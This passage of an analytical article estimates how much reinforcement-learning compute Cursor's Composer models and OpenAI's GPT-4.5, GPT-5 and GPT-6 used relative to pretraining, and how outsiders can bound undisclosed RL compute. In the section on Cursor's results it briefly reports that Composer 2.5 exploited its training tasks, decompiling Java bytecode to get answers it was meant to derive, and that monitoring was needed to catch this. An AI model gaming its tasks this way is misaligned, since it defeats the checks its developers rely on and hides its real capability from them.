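xAI claimed that RL had caught up with pretraining, but only on a slide. Seven months later, a much smaller company made a stronger claim in writing. Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents do much of the programming, and it trains its own models, called Composer, to work there. It released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1, and its post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model".

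By Cursor's account, Composer 1.5's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute was above 1. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had reported only that its ratio for V3.2 exceeded 10%. Composer 1's RL used a twentieth as much compute as Composer 1.5's, so if nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL compute was at least about 5% of pretraining compute. Cursor didn't name the base model or the unit of compute, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into an absolute amount.

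### The Kimi base

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, again without naming the base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users found references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed for an explanation. In a reply quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the base but said only about a quarter of the final model's compute had come from it.

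Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, named Kimi K2.5 as the base. In a chart caption, Cursor wrote that 85% of the model's compute "goes into additional training and RL".

| Model | Base | Cursor's claim | Later training relative to the base's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Not named | Post-training compute above pretraining | More than 1 |
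| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | About a quarter of compute from the base | About 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 85% of compute in additional training and RL | About 5.7 |

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two phases of training. The first was continued pretraining on mostly code. Cursor used most of this phase's compute on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. It then extended the model's context to about 256,000 tokens in a shorter run and finished with a short round of SFT on coding tasks.

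Cursor used a smaller model to test whether continued pretraining helps the RL that follows. It made three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, each with a different amount of continued pretraining, then fine-tuned them and gave each the same RL training. The versions with lower prediction error before RL earned higher rewards after it. So even a company that cares only about the final coding agent has a reason to spend compute on next-token prediction.

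The second phase was RL on software tasks in close copies of real Cursor sessions, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice. Generation and weight updates ran at the same time on separate chips, and the generating chips could switch to newer weights during a rollout. This setup avoids much of the waiting that lowers utilization in simpler RL systems.

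This phase also used a lot of hardware besides the training chips. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other developers, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. The coding environments ran on ordinary servers in four regions, and Cursor's software could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in a single cluster.

The text of the report gives no total for either phase in FLOP, GPU-hours or tokens, and no breakdown of compute between them. On X, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger described the continued pretraining and "high-compute RL" as "a 4x scale-up", but he did not specify what had grown fourfold or from what baseline.

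### Turning the 85% into FLOP

Because Kimi K2.5 is an open model, outsiders can estimate the compute behind the other 15%. Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing to pretrain its earlier model Kimi K2, which it had pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, K2's pretraining took

6 × 3.2e10 × 1.55e13 = 3.0e24 FLOP

Cursor's chart apparently divides the base's 15% into two equal parts. Build Fast with AI (2026) and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* both describe it as showing 7.5% for Kimi K2 and 7.5% for Kimi K2.5. If so, the step from K2 to K2.5 took another 3.0e24 FLOP, which corresponds to roughly 15 trillion more tokens. The rest follows by proportion:

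| Part | Share | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Kimi K2 | 7.5% | 3.0e24 |
| Further pretraining for Kimi K2.5 | 7.5% | 3.0e24 |
| Cursor's additional training and RL | 85% | 3.4e25 |
| Total | 100% | 4.0e25 |

The same method gives about 1.8e25 FLOP for Cursor's part of Composer 2, so the company's own training almost doubled between the two models.

It also hints at the size of Composer 1.5's unnamed base. If Sanger's "4x" compares Composer 2's RL with Composer 1.5's, then Composer 1.5's RL took at most 4.5e24 FLOP. If RL was also nearly all of its post-training, the base's pretraining took less than that, and so less than Kimi K2.5's. This inference rests on a long chain of assumptions, but it suggests that Composer 1.5's post-training compute exceeded its pretraining compute partly because its base was fairly small.

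Cursor could have afforded 3.4e25 FLOP, having raised $2.3 billion the year before. At 40% utilization, that much compute would take about 24 million H100-hours, or $47 million at $2 an hour. At 15%, closer to what RL might achieve, it would take 63 million hours and cost $126 million. Fitting 63 million hours into the 60 days between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 would take about 44,000 H100s. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which do more arithmetic per hour, so it would have needed fewer of them.

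### How much of the 85% was RL

The RL share of Composer 2.5 must be lower than 85%, because Cursor's figure also covers "additional training". Composer 2.5 probably had a new continued-pretraining run, since Cursor used the Muon optimizer for continued pretraining, according to the launch post, but had used AdamW for Composer 2's. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, likewise reports that Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe, including the further pretraining on code.

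If the 85% is a share of FLOP, though, continued pretraining can explain only a modest part of it. Each trillion tokens takes about 1.9e23 FLOP, or 0.5% of the total. Five trillion tokens would leave about 83% for RL and fine-tuning. Even if Cursor had used as many tokens as Moonshot used to pretrain K2, RL and fine-tuning would still account for about 77%. Continued pretraining would have needed nearly 90 trillion tokens to make up half of Cursor's 85%, which is hard to believe for a mix of mostly code.

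But the amount of RL this implies is also hard to believe. At 8 operations per parameter and token, 3.4e25 FLOP is enough for more than 130 trillion tokens. Rollouts for Composer 2.5 could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at 200,000 tokens each, that is about 660 million rollouts. The true number would be much smaller, because attention over text that long takes several times as many operations as this formula counts. But even a tenth as many, 66 million, would require about 4 million different tasks at 16 attempts per task, if Cursor still used each prompt only once. By comparison, DeepSeek had generated 85,000 prompts for V3.2's tool-use training.

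Cursor may have had millions of tasks, but it hasn't published the total. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and could produce them automatically. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to rebuild it, and the existing tests check the result. The size of the implied RL run is still a reason to suspect that the 85% measures something other than the FLOP of the final run.

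### What Cursor may have counted

The 85% may be a share of GPU-hours. Cursor knows its own GPU-hours, but it would have had to estimate Moonshot's, probably from the public token count and an assumed utilization. If the figure does compare GPU-hours, and Cursor's training ran at a third of pretraining's speed, the ratio of Cursor's compute to Moonshot's falls from 5.7 to 1.9 when measured in FLOP, and Cursor's share falls to 65%. At the much lower speed of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the ratio would be between 0.3 and 0.7. Cursor's system was probably much faster than R1-Zero's, because it could generate outputs and update the model at the same time.

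A similar error could arise if Cursor measured its own compute hours and converted them to FLOP. If it assumed 40% utilization but achieved 15%, the true ratio would be 2.1. The figure might also include experiments and failed runs, or leave out the rollouts that Fireworks AI generated. Cursor hasn't addressed any of these possibilities.

Cursor also had an interest in reporting a large share for its own training. Robinson gave the one-quarter figure while defending Cursor against the charge that Composer 2 was mostly another company's model, and the caption that gives the 85% figure describes Composer 2.5 as "an open base with proprietary intelligence". Moonshot partly corroborated Cursor's account by confirming that Cursor had used continued pretraining and "high-compute RL" on its model (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Moonshot gave no amounts, and it described its arrangement with Cursor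 as a commercial partnership.

Cursor's further training likely took more compute than its base model's pretraining, at least for Composer 2.5, but the exact share is uncertain. The claimed ratio for Composer 2.5 is 5.7, so Cursor could have overstated its own compute fivefold and still have used slightly more than Moonshot did for pretraining. For Composer 2, it could have overstated its compute threefold and still have matched pretraining. The margin for Composer 1.5 is unknown because Cursor claimed only that post-training compute was higher.

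### A high ratio on a small base

Exceeding pretraining compute was easier for Cursor than it would be for the largest developers, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, was pretrained with only about 6e24 FLOP. That is between a fiftieth and an eightieth of Grok 3's pretraining compute, which outsiders estimate at 3e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP. If xAI had applied Cursor's 3.4e25 FLOP of later training to Grok 3's base, the ratio of later training to pretraining would have been only 0.07 to 0.11. Cursor's 3.4e25 FLOP is still large in absolute terms, and it falls within the wide range of possible values for Grok 4's RL compute.

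The ratio also doesn't describe how any one company divided its budget, because Moonshot paid for the pretraining and Cursor started from the published weights. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of "the compute budget" went to extra training and RL, but Cursor's own budget included no pretraining from scratch. A company that starts with a free base model will naturally spend its money on later training. Cursor also wanted a model specialized in coding, where tests can check much of the work, while a frontier laboratory has to train for many subjects in which checking is harder.

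Cursor's results nevertheless indicate that a developer can make good use of this much RL compute. Composer 1 and 1.5 share a base model, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of twenty times more RL, although Cursor also taught Composer 1.5 to summarize its own work when it ran out of context. The score rose from 38.0% to 44.2% on CursorBench, the company's private test, and from 40.0% to 47.9% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Cursor also found that Composer 2's average score and its best score across several attempts both improved during RL, which suggests that RL did more than make the model repeat solutions it could already find.

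To get these gains, Cursor had to select or create harder tasks during the run, because Composer 2.5 began to solve most of the existing ones. The model also found ways around the tasks. In one case it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct code it was supposed to work out itself, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch such behaviour. A developer that buys more chips for RL therefore also has to find harder tasks and guard against exploits. Cursor managed this for coding, with perhaps 1e25 FLOP or more.

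### The larger model with SpaceXAI

A model whose pretraining Cursor also had to pay for would be a better test of Cursor's ratio. When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI), using "10x more total compute". In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* put the increase over earlier Cursor models at ten to twenty times.

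Ten times Composer 2.5's total compute, including the Kimi base, would be about 4e26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. However, the multiplier doesn't show how that compute is divided between pretraining and later training. If the two companies used 3.4e25 FLOP after pretraining, as Cursor apparently did for Composer 2.5, that would be 8.5% of the new total. They would have had to use 3.4e26 FLOP to keep the share at 85%.

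The model was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor announced Grok 4.5 as the first model it had trained with SpaceXAI. The companies started from a new pretrained mixture-of-experts model, continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, and then ran RL on problems designed to be too hard for even the best existing models. xAI reports that it used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips for training and scaled up RL, but it does not appear to have given RL's share of the compute.

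The timing offers a weak clue. AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* reports that Musk said in late May that RL on xAI's V9-Medium base would begin within days. If V9-Medium became Grok 4.5, which neither company seems to have confirmed, RL could have run for about six weeks before the launch.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and the joint training continued. Cursor says the later Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and had a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Pretraining and RL compute may therefore both have grown, but Cursor has not said which grew faster.

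## What GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and OpenAI's loss figures show

Cursor's ratio was high partly because its base model was small. Base model size also matters for OpenAI's recent models, at a much larger scale. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. Six months later it released GPT-5, a reasoning model whose final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. In November 2026, it published measurements of how well its base models predict text. These releases and measurements don't show how much RL OpenAI did, but they provide some evidence about pretraining compute, which is part of the total needed to calculate RL's share.

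### The size of GPT-4.5's final run

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final run occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With a peak rate of 1e15 operations per second and an assumed utilization of 40%, the two ends of that estimate give

40,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds = 1.2e26 FLOP

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 1.43e7 seconds = 5.7e26 FLOP

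The range is wide mainly because the number of chips and the number of days are both uncertain. Utilization matters less:

| | Fewest chips and days | Most chips and days |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 86 million | 396 million |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $170 million | $790 million |
| FLOP at 30% utilization | 9.3e25 | 4.3e26 |
| FLOP at 40% utilization | 1.2e26 | 5.7e26 |
| FLOP at 50% utilization | 1.6e26 | 7.1e26 |

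The bottom row is probably too generous. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to spread the training over several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). Slow links between clusters, like those between servers, tend to lower utilization.

Another outside estimate, from a comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies a similar total of 3e26 to 6e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. The comment puts the pretraining of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 at about 3e24 FLOP each, and GPT-4.5's at 100 to 200 times as much.

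A comparison with GPT-4 gives a lower estimate for GPT-4.5. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI was "aiming for another 10x jump", and tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* also puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. That would put GPT-4 near 1e25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 near 1e26. These figures are round powers of ten, so a threefold gap from the other estimates is not a concern.

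The calculations below use 3e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is also the lower of the two estimates for Grok 3's pretraining.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less

Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, mainly because OpenAI seems to have built GPT-5 on a smaller model. By Epoch AI's count, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 used about 1e25 FLOP, o3 used less than about 3e25, roughly the amount assumed for its pretraining alone in the earlier calculations.

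Ord's comparison of token counts is weak evidence that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, which would be 10% to 200% of pretraining compute. If GPT-5's base model took 3e25 FLOP to pretrain, its total would be between 3.3e25 and 9e25 FLOP. Even the top of that range is below 1.2e26 FLOP, the low estimate for GPT-4.5 at 40% utilization.

To reach 3e26 FLOP from the same base, OpenAI would have needed 2.7e26 FLOP of later training, or 45 times the highest plausible value for o3's RL. At 15% utilization, that is 500 million H100-hours. Completing it in the 113 days between the releases of o3 and GPT-5 would have taken more than 180,000 H100s. OpenAI could have started before o3's release, but this would still have been an enormous RL run for mid-2025.

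The weak point in this argument is the size of the base, because a developer can train a small network on far more text than usual, which adds pretraining compute without making the model more expensive to serve. The supply of text limits this in practice. With 100 billion active parameters, 3e26 FLOP of pretraining would take 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Repeated data and synthetic text could supply part of that, but probably not most of it.

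GPT-5's final training run therefore very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total R&D compute, including experiments, probably increased.

### Epoch AI's explanation

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its stock of chips was growing. Epoch AI's explanation starts with the returns on each kind of training. It argues that from about September 2024, developers could gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it increases the total by only 2%.

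Epoch AI illustrates the saving with an invented example of a model given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, well above the $200 million in the example. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate, because Epoch AI had little data for it and the effect depends on the benchmark.

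In this example, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling the original pretraining costs an extra $400 million. This cost advantage shrinks as spending on post-training grows, and it disappears once a developer spends as much on post-training as on pretraining.

That explains the interest in post-training, but OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI wasn't ready to do so. Scaling RL takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model because the model has to generate every attempt. It also takes good tasks, which developers need time to design and collect.

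OpenAI was short of time. Anthropic's models had been better at coding than OpenAI's, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster".

The cost of serving the model may also have mattered. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a smaller model to imitate a large one and served that instead.

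At least one test counts against the simpler explanation that bigger base models had stopped getting better. tmychow used eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was on that trend or slightly above it. The test assumes that a curve for Meta's models also fits OpenAI's, and that the tenfold increase in compute is right. If both assumptions hold, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from its pretraining, and the problem was that post-training could now produce similar gains with much less compute.

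Epoch AI reconstructed this account from the outside, and the parts about OpenAI's deadlines and experiments are educated guesses. The claim about the size of the base model is easier to test, and OpenAI later published relevant data.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed that AI companies use log-perplexity to compare their models and, eventually, to agree on limits to development. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is a base model's average error when it predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. Lower values are better.

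OpenAI runs this test on held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 scored 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to geometric-average probabilities of about 37% (e^−0.99) and 40% for the correct token.

The essay included a plot of 13 models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, observed that GPT-5.2's base differed little from GPT-4's, that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same, and that the renewed improvement began with GPT-5.3. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested the base of its own model, MAI-2, on the same data and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, described that result as roughly similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

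The table has every model for which there is a stated value or comparison:

| Base model | Year | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Similar to GPT-5.5 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | Little changed from GPT-4 | About 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 2026 | Lower than GPT-5.2 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Similar to GPT-4.5 | |
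| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Roughly 0.82 | About 44% |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | 2026 | 0.73 | 48% |

In an analysis of the plot by the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, about seven times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

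Apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not use as the base for its next models, nearly all the progress of the slow period came at its start. The slow line's rate of 0.022 a year adds up to 0.07 to 0.09 over three to four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. The horizontal axis shows release dates, and pretraining ends well before release, so the work behind the turn in February 2026 must have begun in 2025.

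### Gains after pretraining

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. GPT-5.2 could do far more than the original GPT-4, yet its base model was hardly better at predicting code, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than a better base model.

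GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are an even better pair to compare. Their base models had about the same average error on code, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without reasoning training and GPT-5.5 after more than a year of further work on RL. The gap between them therefore comes mostly from what OpenAI did after pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because base models with the same average error on code can differ in other subjects.

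OpenAI's figures don't show how much RL, fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning at the time of use each contributed to those gains, or how much compute was involved. A small amount of RL can produce a large gain, as the Phi-4-reasoning example showed, so RL could account for most of the progress without using most of the compute.

The figures also don't show that pretraining was unimportant in those years. Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and RL as one way to draw them out. He says that GPT-4 was the first model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. If he is right, the RL of 2024 and 2025 depended on a base model at about 0.91.

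He gives a similar example from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss explains all of the progress, since everything else about the models was improving too. OpenAI presumably gave the newer model more or better RL, so this example can't show how much of the progress came from RL and how much from the lower loss.

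For GPT-5, the loss figures do support Epoch AI. Pretraining methods improve over time, so OpenAI should have got more from each FLOP in 2025 than when it trained GPT-4. If its base models up to GPT-5.2 still scored close to GPT-4 and clearly worse than GPT-4.5, the most natural explanation is that they were pretrained with much less compute than GPT-4.5. Training a small network on a very large amount of text could produce the same pattern, because such a network reaches a higher loss than a larger one trained with the same compute, but this approach would run into the data limit described above.

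Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence that pretraining still works. That seems right, and it was already clear from GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The flat stretch reflects OpenAI's choice of base models more than a limit of pretraining.

### How far to trust the series

The main caveat for the RL share is that a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more compute. A better architecture, better training methods or better data can also reduce loss. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and to a lesser degree to automation by its own AI systems, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.

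The problem also affects the flat years. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every year, GPT-5.2 could have matched GPT-4's loss with about 85% less pretraining compute, and the plot would still look flat.

Changes to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. With GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer that increased the vocabulary from 100,000 to about 200,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary covers the same text in fewer tokens, so each token contains more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer uses 5% fewer tokens on code, a score of 0.91 with it is equivalent to 0.865 with the old one. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

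If it did not, pretraining improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the plot suggests, and post-training deserves somewhat less of the credit. In this example the hidden gain is about 0.045, less than a third of the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. The fall in 2026 would be unaffected if OpenAI has kept the same tokenizer since.

Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte in future, which avoids the problem by measuring error per byte of text instead of per token. Bits per byte equals the log-perplexity divided by 0.693 and by the average number of bytes per token. At four bytes per token, MAI-2's 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. MAI-2 did not need the conversion because it shares OpenAI's tokenizer.

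Toby Ord suspects more broadly that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it but points out that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small dataset need not create a false trend, because every model is tested on the same text and random quirks in it affect them all. A systematic bias would be more serious. If the held-out code is recent, for example, newer models have an advantage because their training data includes more code that uses the same libraries and conventions. A larger proportion of code in the training data would also lower the loss on held-out code without making the model better at everything else. A second series of losses, measured on ordinary prose, would help to settle the matter.

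OpenAI chose its codebase because this is the measurement it relies on most in its own work. Pachocki concedes that code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. He notes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would score above 0, and reductions get harder near that minimum. Being near this minimum can't explain the flat stretch, however, because later models scored much lower.

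PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove a model is accurate. That would matter for Pachocki's proposed safety limit, but it does little to weaken the series as evidence about pretraining. Suleyman's warning that scores from different companies are not directly comparable is more relevant here. Apart from MAI-2, which Microsoft could test on OpenAI's dataset, the series can't show whether other developers also had a flat period followed by a fast one.

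Despite these objections, the 2026 improvement still looks real, though its size is uncertain. The flat stretch is less certain, because the tokenizer change and more efficient training would both hide progress in those years.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, reasoning that OpenAI could not keep raising post-training compute so quickly without raising the total. It cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. For o3 in April 2025, the plausible range was 1% to 20% of pretraining compute. At that growth rate, post-training compute would equal pretraining compute between July and December that year. Another tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute by 5.5.

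OpenAI was also adding chips quickly. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was projected in 2025 to have about 400,000 new Nvidia chips in 2026, each with roughly 2.5 times the peak rate of an H100. At 40% utilization, about 39,000 of them could match GPT-4.5's 3e26 FLOP in 90 days, so OpenAI could have exceeded GPT-4.5's compute with a tenth of the site's chips. However, Epoch AI said that a shortage of good pretraining data or RL tasks might hold OpenAI back.

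GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits the forecast, but it does not quantify them.

GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute. If its loss was no lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.82, that tenfold increase reduced the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 by at most 0.09. At that rate, reaching GPT-6.2's 0.76 through compute alone would take at least about 46 times GPT-4's compute, or nearly five times GPT-4.5's.

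But OpenAI also improved its methods. If they had become five times as efficient since GPT-4.5, which is plausible after more than a year and a half of research, GPT-6.2's base could have taken no more compute than GPT-4.5's. The forecast could still come true in that case, because it covers all training compute, including RL. It is probably right, but the evidence for it is a better base model and a large supply of chips, neither of which is an estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6.

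### What this means for the RL share

As with Cursor's models, a smaller base model raises the RL share even if the amount of RL stays the same. In Epoch AI's example, post-training rises from 1% to 9% of the total while spending on it stays at $2 million. Part of any rise in OpenAI's RL share between 2024 and 2025 could therefore have come from its decision not to build on GPT-4.5.

The renewed progress in pretraining could have brought RL's share of training compute back down in 2026, but the size of the drop depends on how OpenAI made that progress. If it found better methods and used the same number of FLOP, the share would not change.

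If the company did use more FLOP, it matters whether it held RL compute constant or the number of RL tokens. By the usual counting rules, RL takes 8 operations per parameter and token and pretraining takes 6. The number of parameters cancels when one is divided by the other:

r = (8 × parameters × RL tokens) / (6 × parameters × pretraining tokens) = 1.33 × RL tokens / pretraining tokens

A larger network increases RL compute and pretraining compute in the same proportion, so only additional pretraining text lowers the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. If a developer raises pretraining compute tenfold by using 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many pretraining tokens, and keeps the number of RL tokens the same, the ratio falls by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10.

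The table starts from a hypothetical model with 3e25 FLOP each of pretraining and RL, and shows how its successor's RL share would change:

| Change in the successor | Pretraining | RL | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining methods, same compute | 3e25 | 3e25 | 50% |
| Ten times the pretraining compute, same RL compute | 3e26 | 3e25 | 9% |
| Ten times the pretraining compute, same RL tokens | 3e26 | 9.5e25 | 24% |
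| Ten times the compute for both | 3e26 | 3e26 | 50% |

The second row is the least likely for OpenAI, which named RL as one of its big bets when it announced GPT-6 Astra. Choosing between the other rows would require a figure for RL compute. The last row would be demanding but possible. At 15% utilization, 3e26 FLOP of RL would occupy 100,000 of the chips planned for Abilene for about 93 days.

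## Bounding RL compute that developers do not disclose

OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6's RL compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from what they can see or guess: release dates, numbers of chips, open models with similar scores, growth rates and prices. Some of these methods give an upper limit, and others give only a rough estimate.

### Release dates and cluster size

A developer can't use more compute between two releases than its chips can supply:

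RL FLOP ≤ chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds between releases

Suppose a developer releases two models 60 days apart, both built on the same base, and its largest cluster has 100,000 H100s. If every chip did nothing but RL for the second model, at 15% utilization, the total would be

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.15 × 5.18e6 seconds = 7.8e25 FLOP

The second model's additional RL therefore took at most about 8e25 FLOP. The resulting limit on the RL share depends heavily on how much compute the base took to pretrain. The ratio of this RL to pretraining is at most 0.26 if pretraining took 3e26 FLOP, but could be as high as 2.6 if it took 3e25 FLOP.

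The same chips supply 144 million GPU-hours regardless of utilization. Converting that limit to FLOP requires a utilization estimate, and 15% is a mid-range value, so it doesn't give a strict maximum. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. Its appendix gives a lower range for RL, with 80% of the probability between 1% and 10%. RL utilization of 1% to 20% puts the 60-day limit between 5e24 and 1e26 FLOP, and a strict maximum requires a utilization of at least 20%.

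Very large clusters may struggle to reach even 15%. In an April 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, a former Google engineer who heads the chip start-up MatX, said that the number of answers a model must generate at once to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy is about 300 times the ratio of its total parameters to its active ones. Pope used a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek-V3's parameter counts give 18, or about 5,400 answers. If half of the 100,000 chips generated rollouts in groups of 72, the size of a rack in Nvidia's newer systems, they would need almost 4 million answers in progress. A developer without enough tasks to generate that many would leave arithmetic units idle while the chips read from memory.

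The limit can also be too low, for three reasons.

RL for the second model can start before the first one is released. If it started 60 days before that release, the developer had twice as long to run it, and the limit doubles to 1.6e26 FLOP.

The developer may also use more than one cluster. Rollouts are independent, so distant data centres can generate them, as they did for Cursor in the United States and Europe. The size of a single cluster therefore limits RL less than it limits pretraining. Epoch AI estimates the total capacity of five large developers, but its figures combine research, training and serving. It estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. For a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s, the 60-day limit would be 8e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data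 centre has doubled every seven months, so a record from a year ago is too low as a current figure by a factor of about 3.3.

If the second model has a new base, its RL could have begun whenever that base was ready, so the gap between releases is weak evidence of how long the RL lasted. Version numbers are a poor guide to whether the base is new. OpenAI's loss figures show a better base for GPT-5.3 than for GPT-5.2, despite the small change in version number. If the base is the same and the developer continued from the earlier model's weights, the limit covers only the new RL, and the total must also include the earlier model's RL.

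Sharing a cluster lowers the upper bound on RL compute, because the same chips also run experiments, serve customers and pretrain the next model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. If a fifth of the 100,000 chips were used for the final RL run, the run took at most 1.6e25 FLOP.

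The limit can be very loose, as it was for o3. OpenAI released o3 about four months after the full version of o1, reportedly using the same base model. Assuming it had 100,000 H100s, OpenAI could have done up to 1.6e26 FLOP of RL in that time. The other evidence suggests 3e23 to 6e24 FLOP, between 26 and 500 times less. The limit was correct but nearly useless as an estimate. It is more useful for testing very large claims, such as the claim that Grok 4's RL compute matched its pretraining compute.

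### Scaling from an open model

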